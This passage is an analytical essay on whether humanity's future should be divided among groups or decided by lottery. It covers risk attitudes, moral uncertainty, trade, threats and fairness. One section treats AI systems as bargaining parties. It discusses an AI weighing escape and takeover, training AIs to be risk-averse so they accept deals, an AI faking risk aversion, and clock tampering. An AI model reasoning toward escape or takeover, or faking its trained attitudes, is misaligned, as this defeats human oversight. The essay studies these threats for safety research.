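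Groups that care about rank can prefer a lottery to a guaranteed share even if their utility isn't convex in the ordinary sense. If A and B each care only about having more than the other, an unequal division satisfies one of them completely and the other not at all. The group due to receive the smaller share of 49 units would much rather toss a coin for everything. If they care instead about the size of the gap, their utility is linear in their own share, and they are indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed share equal to its average result.

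### AI systems as parties

An AI might have none of the ordinary human wants that a modest amount of resources can mostly satisfy, but its developers might be able to choose its attitude to risk. Salamon's talk illustrates this possibility with an AI confined to a box. The AI estimates that if it tries to escape, it has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance of being caught and shut down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward.

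Salamon considers an AI that wants copies of some genome, up to n of them. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 percent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough for n copies. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI prefers the gamble.

If n is far larger still, the AI might think there is a 10^-20 chance that unknown physics would let it make 10^200 copies. That possibility would outweigh anything it could do with ordinary matter, so it would devote everything to physics experiments. Twice the resources probably wouldn't double its chance of a breakthrough, so the AI could be risk-averse about resources even if it considers twice as many copies twice as good.

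Salamon hopes that risk-averse AIs and people could both gain from a guaranteed split of the universe instead of gambling on it. She presents the idea as an extra safety measure that nobody should count on. The AI has to believe that people will keep their promise, and that this is more likely than its own escape.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) turns this idea into a proposal for training. It starts with an AI that values paperclips linearly and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources, even if it trusted them completely. If it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer at least 98 percent.

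Forethought recommends training AIs to have *constant absolute risk aversion* instead. Its running example is the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Wealth of $100 gives a utility of 0.63 and $500 gives 0.993, so owning the rest of the universe would add less than 0.007.

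Suppose this AI also has a 50 percent chance of taking over and believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they offer. It gets nothing if its rebellion fails or if people break their promise. The smallest offer, x dollars, that it will accept comes from comparing its two options:

1. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because winning the universe is worth almost exactly 1.
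2. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)).
3. The two are equal when exp(−0.01x) = 1 − 0.5/0.51, which is 1/51.
4. Taking logarithms gives x = 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18.

According to Forethought, any offer above about $394 persuades the AI to cooperate. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Most of that money makes up for the AI's distrust. With the same 50 percent chance of takeover, the minimum offer depends on how likely the AI thinks payment is:

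| Chance of payment if it cooperates | Least it will accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | $69 |
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | no amount is enough |

In effect, an AI like this tries to maximise its chance of getting a few hundred dollars. It would choose a guaranteed share of the universe, however small a fraction, over a lottery for the whole if it thought it was more likely to receive the share than to win the lottery. Increasing the share, even to a million galaxies, wouldn't make up for doubts about whether the guarantee would be honoured.

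The low price also depends on there being a single decision-maker that knows its odds and cares only about wealth. Many copies of the same AI may run at once, and if they don't care about one another's income, each needs its own wage. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly because people may misjudge the AI's attitudes and because the AI may deserve fair pay.

The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than the example might suggest. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI is nearly neutral about gambles with a thousand dollars at stake, but it still settles for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Too much caution is also a problem. An AI with a coefficient of 0.1 would rather try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

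Forethought prefers constant absolute risk aversion because an AI with this kind of utility function accepts the same gambles however wealthy it is. A party with square-root utility takes more risks once it has something it can't lose, but this AI doesn't, so paying it wouldn't make it bolder. Offering it a long series of independent gambles wouldn't help either, because if it dislikes each one, it dislikes the whole series. Choosing a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe is odd, but Forethought concludes that such an AI would have no obvious reason to argue itself out of its preferences.

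### Objections to the cheap bargain

The same table shows why the bargain fails with a sufficiently powerful AI. If it is 99.9 percent sure of winning, people would have to convince it that their promise was more reliable than that. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could then help make later ones safe. A weaker AI might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test.

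An AI that cares about human welfare in this way could also be dangerous. Because it weighs losses so heavily, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly increase the risk of a hellish future. Forethought notes that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Pettigrew drew a similar conclusion about risk-averse people. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

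Cooperation might be risky for an AI that cares about what happens in the rest of the world. If it wants paperclips, accepting a small payment leaves others in control of most of the future, and the number of paperclips they make could vary enormously. Taking over would remove that uncertainty. In Forethought's example, where a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 paperclips, it calculates that allowing for any amount of such uncertainty raises the necessary payment only slightly, from about 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18.

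A more serious difficulty follows from Forethought's own argument about wealth. Suppose training succeeds almost perfectly, but the AI also gains one trillionth of a point of utility from every dollar. Tests with ordinary sums would probably not reveal this. If the prize were worth 10^20 dollars, nearly a million times the world's current annual output, this linear part would be worth 100 million points, while the rest of the AI's utility could be worth at most 1. The AI would again demand about 98 percent of the prize. Forethought argues that risk aversion is a broad target, because developers don't need the AI to have any exact utility function. That seems right about how steeply the function bends at first, but the AI's utility must also level off at stakes far larger than any in its training.

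Forethought acknowledges that attitudes learned from small gambles may not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, and that nobody can safely give an AI such a chance in training. It also conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about resources would change its underlying goals, because a rational and well-informed AI whose goals are linear in resources would not behave that way. But an AI that understands its situation could fake risk aversion, so Forethought proposes training for it early, before the AI is able to fake it.

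### Measuring and training risk attitudes

Some language models are already cautious, perhaps as a side effect of other training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent.

Some models may not have a stable attitude toward risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that reasoning models choose fairly rationally and give similar answers however a gamble is worded. Conversational models choose differently depending on the order of the options and whether the question mentions gains or losses, so a single utility function would describe them poorly.

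*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Forethought's proposal so far. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested it on imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2 percent of the time at the highest stakes. That rose to around 70 percent after training on worked examples, 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent when they adjusted the model's internal activity directly. They found similar effects in other models. The carry-over to higher stakes is impressive, but a model that fails to cooperate three times in ten is not a safeguard against takeover, and Zhang and colleagues say the carry-over is not yet reliable enough.

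Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead described the desired character in first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in front of them. In one test question, a model with an imaginary $70,000 in the bank chooses between two gambles. The first gives it an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000, and the second a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000. In either gamble, it otherwise loses everything. The second is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the first has higher expected utility under the target utility function.

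Two Gemma models eventually learned to choose about as cautiously as they did when the description was in their instructions, but two Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions still chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on examples. For the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

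All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Salamon had considered building an AI that cared so much about the next second's reward that it wouldn't plan an escape, though she worried that it might tamper with its clock. An impatient AI might accept a small reward now in a bargain over the long-run future, but promising it a share of distant galaxies would do little to keep it cooperative.

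## What a divided and an undivided future are worth in expectation

So far each group has judged the two arrangements by its own values. An impartial outsider might want the future to go as well as possible without knowing which group is right about what that means. The outsider then has to average over moral views as well as over the possible results of a draw.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Under this rule, a judge averages an option's value across moral views, weighting each view by the probability that it is correct.

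### When the two arrangements tie

In a simple example, ten groups have different values, and each gets either a 10 percent chance of winning everything or a guaranteed 10 percent of the resources. One group is right about what is valuable, and a future in which it uses everything is worth 100. The example assumes that value is proportional to the resources this group uses, that the other nine groups produce nothing of value, and that what happens in one region has no effect on the others. Guaranteed shares are then worth 10 for certain. The lottery has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100, so it is also worth 10 on average.

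The judge's opinion about which group is right makes no difference, because all ten have the same chance and the same share. The two arrangements also remain equal in expected value if groups partly agree. If one other group's use of resources is 40 percent as good as the best use by the standards of the right view, that group adds 4 points to the expected value of each arrangement.

The tie holds only when each group's chance in the lottery equals its share in the division. A judge who could also set those numbers might prefer to give everything to one group. Suppose the judge thinks one group has a 28 percent chance of being right and each of the other nine has an 8 percent chance. Giving everything to the favourite is worth 28 on average, while an equal lottery or an equal division is worth 10. The other nine groups would hardly agree to give the favourite everything, which is one reason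 to take the numbers as given.

Other rules for handling moral uncertainty can be just as lopsided. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the cosmos between modest and expansive values, mentions the rule of following whichever theory seems most likely. Someone 51 percent confident in one theory would then give it every galaxy. The essay claims that maximising expected choiceworthiness would lead to a division instead, as would a bargain between the theories or an imaginary parliament of their delegates. But maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to a division only if one theory's aims require few resources or the theories' aims require different resources. If value increases linearly with the number of galaxies under both theories, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to one of them.

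Expected choiceworthiness is also open to fanaticism, the problem in Baker's title. A decision theory is fanatical if very unlikely possibilities with enormous stakes can dominate its recommendations. If a judge gave 1 percent credence to a moral view on which the future matters a million times more than on the others, that view would outweigh all the rest. But if that view is linear, it ranks the lottery and the shares equally, so the choice depends on the other views. The high-stakes view determines the choice only if it ranks one option above the other. For example, the view that one enormous brain is best would rank the lottery higher.

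All this assumes that the judge can compare how much is at stake on different moral views. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways to do so, such as treating the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes as equal on every view, and notes that there is no consensus on which is correct.

### Breaking the tie with ten groups

Small changes in what the right view considers valuable can give either arrangement a large advantage. In the last row of this table, one of the other nine groups would do something seriously wrong with whatever it controlled.

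| What the right view holds | Worth of ten guaranteed shares | Average worth of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the resources are twice as good | 10 | 10 |
| Value grows with the square root of resources | 32 | 10 |
| 1 percent of the resources is enough | 100 | 10 |
| Less than 20 percent is useless | 0 | 10 |
| Value is linear, but a serious wrong anywhere spoils everything | 0 | 10 |

If the right view needs only 1 percent of the resources, a 10 percent share is certain to satisfy it, while the lottery does so one time in ten. The number of groups matters too. Suppose there are 100 candidate views, one of them right, and nobody knows which. A deal between ten randomly chosen groups has a 10 percent chance of including the right view, while a deal between all 100 is certain to include it and gives it the 1 percent it needs. For a linear view, both deals are worth 1 point on average,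 because the better chance of inclusion comes with a smaller share.

Some views that look easy to satisfy may not be. For example, a view might put a ceiling on total value but count everything in the universe towards it, including what alien civilisations have produced. Forethought points out that if the universe already contains a great deal of value, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over a small range a curve is close to a straight line. Drawing lots and dividing the future are then nearly tied again on this view. This doesn't apply to someone who just wants humanity to survive, because nothing aliens do can satisfy that.

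The risk of serious wrongs can favour the lottery. If one of the ten groups would run a region of slavery or torture, guaranteed shares ensure that the region will exist. The lottery gives a 90 percent chance that it never exists and a 10 percent chance that it covers everything. When nobody knows which groups would do such things, dividing the future into more shares raises the chance that at least one group will. If each group has an independent 5 percent chance of doing serious wrong, the chance that it happens in at least one region is 40 percent with ten shares and 99 percent with a hundred. Under the lottery, the chance is 5 percent however many groups take part.

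Whether that favours the lottery depends on whether the size of the wrong matters. Most people would think a galaxy of torture worse than a single torture chamber. If harm is proportional to its extent, one bad region for certain is as bad on average as a one-in-ten chance of ten such regions, so division and the lottery are tied again. Forethought finds it at least fairly plausible that a hellish future ten times as large is ten times as bad.

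Someone could combine that view of harm with a low ceiling on good, so that 1 percent of the resources provides all the good there can be while harm keeps growing with the amount of resources used. Shares still beat the lottery by 90 points, because the expected harm is the same under both. But that advantage might be trivial. There are roughly 10^22 reachable star systems, and if a wonderful civilisation in one of them is already near the ceiling, the possible harm is vastly greater than the possible good. Someone who held this view would care much more about banning the worst uses of resources than about whether the groups chose shares or a lottery.

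### What the groups can do for one another

The tie also assumes that the regions don't affect each other. Groups that coexist could trade, but a lottery winner that controls everything would have no one to trade with. Forethought gives the possibility of trade as a reason for a morally uncertain person to prefer a diverse future to betting everything on one value system. With even two systems, people could also compare them and perhaps leave the worse one.

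The simplest trades involve resources that the groups value differently. Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets for the iron and carbon in steel paperclips and another that needs stars to power simulations of happy lives. Suppose the paperclip makers get 90 percent of their value from planets and 10 percent from stars, and the simulators get the reverse. Splitting the planets and stars equally gives each faction 50 points out of 100, which is also the expected value of an even lottery for everything. If the paperclip makers instead take all the planets and the simulators take all the stars, each faction gets 90.

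Groups might also differ in where they want resources, how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept. *Stratified Utopia* bases its whole proposal on such differences. People's ordinary wants would govern Earth and its surroundings, and the distant galaxies would be used to satisfy values that demand ever more resources. The essay suggests that each side might get 99 percent of what it wants, and puts the chance of something like this happening at about 5 percent.

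Two groups can also build something that serves both their views. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings with plenty of both. Tomasik shows how this affects a division by adapting his example of a paperclip maker and a staple maker who split the resources two to one. Suppose someone invents a staple with room inside for paperclips, so that every unit spent on staples also produces half a unit's worth of paperclips. The two makers could then spend half the resources on each product, which would give the paperclip maker 75 percent of its maximum instead of 67 and the staple maker 50 percent instead of 33. Without a deal, the staple maker would have no reason to put paperclips inside its staples.

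In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that such hybrids would help much when both views are linear. A linear view wants as much value as possible from every unit of resources, and the best way to get it is probably very specific. Two people might agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which physical structures feel it most efficiently or which experiences are best. A structure that is close to ideal for one may be nearly worthless to the other. Two groups with equal shares both do better by making a hybrid everywhere than by using their shares separately only if, on each view, the hybrid is more than half as good as that view's own best use of the same resources.

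Similar values can make trade harder. In one of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

If two groups divide the resources equally, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets, since each already has half. With ten groups the limit is tenfold, but to approach it the hybrid would have to be nearly ideal on all ten views.

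### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear views can gain much more from a different kind of trade. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and cares almost nothing about anyone else's.

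If each person acts alone, they make simulations and get 1,000 units of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets 1 unit from each of a million galaxies. That total of 1,000,000 units makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. Forethought calls this kind of good a *moral public good*, because people want it to exist for moral reasons and benefit from it no matter who provides it.

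In a more detailed version, 10 billion people have a total of $100 trillion. They want basic goods, which they soon have enough of. They also value simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. Forethought compares one person controlling all the money with everyone having an equal amount:

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
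| One person | $400 | nearly everything | nothing |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

A division does no better than a single ruler here unless the shareholders coordinate and there are enough of them. With linear values and equal shares, if each party values its private good k times as much as a shared good, they gain by switching to the shared good only if there are more than k parties. The million people easily meet this condition, but ten groups or two great powers with the same preferences wouldn't. A deal between the United States and China would produce this gain only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its own favourite use of the resources, or if each passed its share on to many people who could cooperate.

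Coordination is difficult even when everyone would gain from it. In the example with a million galaxies, any one person who goes back to making simulations gains 1,000 units and loses only 1. Governments usually solve this free-rider problem with taxes. Guaranteed shares come with no such tax, so the groups would have to agree to one as part of the original deal. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but it now thinks the problem is surprisingly hard to escape. Someone might even alter their own mind to stop valuing the shared good, and so avoid contributing to it.

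Sometimes a single ruler would fund more of the shared good. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and each of ten groups needs 10 units to satisfy its private wants completely. With equal shares, each group spends its 10 units on itself, leaving nothing for the shared good. A lottery winner would spend 10 units on its own wants and might spend the other 90 on the shared good. Cooperation between the ten groups wouldn't lead them to fund the shared good if each valued a unit of it at less than a tenth of a unit of private goods. Forethought also considers people who spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, as many donors seem to today. The amount they spend on shared goods doesn't depend on whether they coordinate or how many owners there are.

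A lottery winner might have another reason to fund shared goods. Under a speculative idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds, a person treats their choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. A winner who accepted this could see funding a shared good as a sign that many distant rulers were doing the same, so wide ownership on Earth would matter less. This reason applies only to winners who accept its decision theory and think their choices are closely enough linked to those of others.

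The impartial judge would welcome a thousandfold gain by the parties' own standards only if the shared good really is good. People could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, which Forethought would consider worse than everyone spending the same resources on themselves. They may also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. If a billion nationalists value their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a good shared by all 10 billion people, they will pool their resources for the nation, since this gives them ten times as much value as joining a global pool.

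### What coexistence costs

Dividing the future also means that each group has to put up with what the others do. Suppose nine of ten groups want to run computations that cause suffering, because painless ones take 1 percent more resources. The tenth group cares mainly about preventing suffering. Tomasik compares this to pollution and suggests that the tenth group could give the others resources in exchange for switching. If it held 10 of the 100 units, it would need to give up only about 0.9 units to make up for the extra resources used by painless computing in the other 90. Under the lottery, there would be a 90 percent chance that one of the other nine groups would win and use the painful method everywhere, and the tenth group would have nothing to offer it to stop. So even the group that most dislikes what the others do may do better with a guaranteed share than with the lottery.

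A group known to give up resources to reduce suffering is a good target for extortion, because another group could threaten to cause suffering it would otherwise have no reason to cause. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger in any future where groups with many different values bargain. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

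If doing harm takes far fewer resources than doing good, very few carried-out threats can do great damage. For example, if a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats outweighs all the good done with the other 99 percent. Even if nobody carries out a threat, the groups least willing to make threats, which may well include people with the right values, could lose most of their shares to the others.

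After a lottery, no other group inside the winner's territory can threaten it, although groups could threaten one another before the draw to get better odds. Forethought says that it has not looked deeply into threats and that little has been published on them, partly because discussing them might make them more likely. It isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. The value of a divided future may depend more on whether threats can be prevented than on the gains from trade.

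Dividing the future also duplicates effort, though this is a smaller loss. If each government needs 1 unit of resources for its fixed overhead, ten governments need 10 units and a single government needs 1. Groups can at least copy one another's scientific discoveries with almost no effort.

### What is hard to divide

Galaxies are easy to divide, but some of the things people care about most are not. Religious believers care about specific places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges, that no other planet could replace. Trading nearby resources for distant ones works well when only one group wants Earth, but much less well when two groups want the same place. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a deal if the other side also gives up something it holds sacred.

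Groups could instead take turns governing everything. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving ordinary human values the first million years and more demanding values all the time afterwards. The essay argues for dividing space instead, because dividing time means that someone eventually converts people's descendants and sacred places to another use.

Laws are also hard to divide when actions in one region affect all the others. Some physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, a process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached. If ten independent governments each had a 1 percent chance of setting it off, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent. Under a single government the risk would be only 1 percent, if it depended on the number of separate decisions rather than the amount of activity.

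Common government has drawbacks too. In one of Forethought's thought experiments, a strong world government eliminates a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule and lack of diversity make the future 5 percent less valuable. The future is then worth 95 percent of its potential, compared with an expected 99 percent without that government. A common authority over guaranteed shares could also let a majority ban activities that it doesn't care for but a minority values highly. To protect minority views, a division would need to limit common laws to matters such as threats, extreme cruelty and dangers to everyone, and the groups may not agree on what counts as extreme cruelty.

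The groups would also need common rules for expanding into space. Without them, whoever launched the fastest probes could take most of the territory. Tomasik's single mixed plan would avoid this, but the groups would have to agree on it.

Nobody knows how much there is to divide. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity meets expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Promising a group 10 percent of whatever humanity reaches spreads this risk evenly, while promising it particular distant galaxies could leave it with nothing.

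### Whether division makes a middling future likely

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If so, people who want to improve the long-run future should concentrate on avoiding catastrophe, because making an already good future slightly better would add little. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this, and one of its main reasons is that different groups may divide the resources. Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly any other, the groups that choose it might control any fraction of the cosmos, so the future could have any value from almost nothing to the maximum.

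If only one of the ten groups makes the best use of resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, guaranteed shares give a future worth 10 out of 100. The lottery gives one worth either 100 or almost 0, which is the pattern Bostrom described. So this argument works if the groups divide the future, but not if one of them wins everything.

Division can still produce a very good or very bad future. If the right view needs only 1 percent of the resources, dividing them into ten shares produces a nearly perfect future. Very successful trade could do the same, while threats that are carried out could make the future worse than empty space. If value is linear in resources and people with the right values control only a millionth of them, a division without trade is worth almost nothing. Forethought's argument is strongest when the right view is linear, the group that holds it is fairly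 large, and the groups have little effect on one another.

Those are nearly the conditions for the tie. Suppose someone could raise the right group's share of a divided future, or its chance of winning the lottery, from 10 to 11 percent. Either change would add 1 point of expected value. Under the lottery, this gain would count as a lower risk of catastrophe, whereas a division would improve the future without changing that risk. Someone who cares only about expected value has the same reason to seek the increase in both cases.

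MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he raises that to between 5 and 10 percent, partly because of the prospects for trade. An average like that could come from a guaranteed small share of the cosmos for people with the right values, or from a small chance that they control all of it.

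## Whether an equal chance is as fair as an equal share

Expected value does not measure who gets what. If A and B both have linear utility, giving all 100 units to A, tossing a coin for them and dividing them equally all produce the same total expected utility. Yet giving everything to A outright seems unfair to B. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this to attack utilitarianism, and the debate he started helps show whether a draw is as fair as a division.

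### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond criticized a theorem from John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person in it is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, which is the total utility if everyone counts equally.

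*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, describes a case with two claimants and one prize. A claimant has a utility of 1 with the prize and 0 without it. The first two rows of this table show Diamond's options, and the last adds an equal division between two groups with linear utility.

| Option | If heads | If tails | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Total |
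|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Divide equally | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Diamond thought the toss was better than choosing A, because it gives B a chance. That preference breaks the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which says that replacing one possible result of a gamble with an equally good one makes the gamble neither better nor worse. Choosing A and tossing the coin have the same result if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the first gives the prize to A and the second gives it to B. An impartial society should consider those results equally good, so under the axiom it should be indifferent between the two options. Diamond accepted this reasoning for a person's private choices but rejected it for society, which he thought could also care about how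 it reaches a result.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists are not exempt from the rules of rational choice. If anything, he thought, people should follow those rules more strictly when they decide for others. A defender of his theory can also explain much of the coin's appeal. Tossing it stops officials from favouring their friends and spares the loser an insult. These benefits belong in the utilities, and including them makes the toss better without breaking any axiom.

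In his second argument for utilitarianism, Harsanyi asks what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. A person who might be either A or B has a 50% chance of the prize even if A always gets it, so the coin toss doesn't improve their chances. But this is unlikely to satisfy B, who knows he isn't A.

### The demand for a second toss

Anyone who values fair chances for their own sake has a problem after the lots are drawn. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Suppose her daughter wins. Her son can point out that before the toss his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and that she now has the same two options. If their mother tosses again and he wins, his sister can make the same argument.

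Machina answers that the mother can refuse because her son has already had his chance. This seems right, but then she has to consider a risk that can no longer affect who gets the treat. Someone who follows expected utility theory ignores such risks.

Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that philosophers have mostly debated this kind of inconsistency over time in connection with aversion to risk and to unknown odds, but that similar considerations apply to fairness. A common argument is that people whose preferences break the independence axiom end up badly off by their own standards when they make a series of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) disputes this. If someone values a fair gamble for its own sake, and not just for its possible outcomes, their later choices don't prove them irrational. The mother may be getting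 what she wants, which includes having given both children a chance.

Another solution is to include how an outcome came about in its description. The mother could assign 10 points to her daughter being picked for the treat, and 10.1 points to her daughter getting it after a fair toss. Tossing once is then better than picking, and tossing again adds nothing. But the usual proofs of expected utility theory assume that any outcome can occur with any probability, including certainty, and it makes little sense for a child to be certain to win a fair toss. The theory also rules out very little if people can add any feature they like to the outcomes.

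A group that lost a draw for the future could make the son's argument. Whether anyone could hold the group to the result is a separate problem. Groups with equal shares don't have the same grounds for such a demand, because no later event makes a new division fairer as long as their claims stay equal.

### Equality before and after the draw

So far, the comparison has been between a coin toss and simply choosing someone. To compare the toss with an equal division, a judge also has to decide whether to look for equality before or after the toss.

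Suppose a judge measures fairness by multiplying A's utility by B's. For any given total, the product is higher when their utilities are closer together. The judge can multiply their expected utilities before the draw, or multiply their actual utilities after each possible result and average the products. The last column is for a judge who gives both methods equal weight.

| Option | Score before the draw | Average score after the draw | Both, equally weighted |
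|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Divide equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A judge who looks only at each side's chances before the draw thinks the toss and the division are equally fair. A judge who looks only at the results thinks the toss is no better than choosing A. A judge who considers both ranks the division first, the toss second and choosing A last, as most people probably would.

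That ranking can conflict with what the groups want. Suppose dividing the resources wastes a fifth of them, perhaps on duplicate governments, so that each group gets a utility of 0.4. Both groups would prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The mixed judge still prefers the division, scoring it 0.16 against 0.125 for the coin toss, and would prefer it until the waste reached about 29 percent.

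Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that economists apply the *Pareto principle*, which says that society should respect unanimous preferences, either before or after uncertainty is resolved. The mixed judge violates the version applied beforehand. Someone who accepts that version will ask who is wronged by a toss that both groups prefer, since even the group that loses preferred it before the draw.

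The conflict disappears if both groups are risk-averse, because they then prefer equal shares. It is greatest for groups with squared utility, for which half the resources are worth only 0.25. Even the mixed judge would let them toss a coin, since the division now scores about 0.06 and the toss still scores 0.125. A judge who cared only about equality afterwards would make both groups divide the resources against their wishes.

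### Deciding early or waiting

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) investigated which social choice rules give the same result whether society applies them before or after an uncertainty is resolved. In his model, a utility allocation lists how much utility each person gets, and a rule selects one allocation from any set of feasible allocations. The sets must be *convex*, meaning that any average of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and *comprehensive*, meaning that it is always possible to give people less.

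Suppose the feasible set will turn out to be S with probability p and T otherwise. Society can wait to see which it is, or it can choose now from the set of averages, pS + (1 − p)T. If f is the rule, timing makes no difference when

f(pS + (1 − p)T) = p f(S) + (1 − p) f(T).

This is a linearity condition. Myerson proved that any rule that satisfies it and is Pareto optimal, meaning that it never selects an allocation when another would be better for everyone, must be utilitarian. Such a rule maximises a sum of utilities, possibly giving some people more weight than others.

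An example shows why equality depends on timing. Suppose the resources will turn out to suit either A's purposes or B's, with equal probability. The group they suit gets 2 points of utility from each of the 100 units, and the other group gets 1.

| Rule | Decision made beforehand | Decision made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | Everything to the group the resources suit, for an average of 100 points each | The same |
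| Equal utility, as high as possible | Everything to the group the resources suit, for an average of 100 points each | A third to the group they suit and two-thirds to the other, for about 67 points each |

An egalitarian who decides early would choose something very like a lottery for control, in which the nature of the resources determines the winner, while one who waits would divide the resources. The early decision is better for both groups on average, but the group that the resources don't suit will get nothing and will wish the decision had been made later.

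Myerson also proved a result using a weaker condition, concavity, which requires that nobody expects to do worse by deciding early. If a rule satisfies this condition, is Pareto optimal and doesn't depend on alternatives it wouldn't have selected, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The Nash bargaining solution meets the last two conditions but is neither, so under it at least one group would sometimes expect to do better by waiting. Someone who wants timing never to matter has to accept a utilitarian rule, but a simple utilitarian sees nothing unfair about giving everything to A in Diamond's example.

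### Claims to something that can be divided

The philosopher John Broome explained why a lottery can be fair, though not perfectly fair. On his account, a *claim* to a good is a reason, owed to a particular person, for that person to have it. A sick person may have a claim to medicine, for example, but a stranger who would merely enjoy having it does not. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

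Two patients with equal claims to a single kidney cannot share it equally. Broome thought that giving each patient an equal chance partly satisfies both claims, because a chance is a kind of substitute for the kidney. After the draw, one patient has had a chance and a kidney, while the other has had only a chance. That is still unfair, but less so than if a doctor had simply picked one of them.

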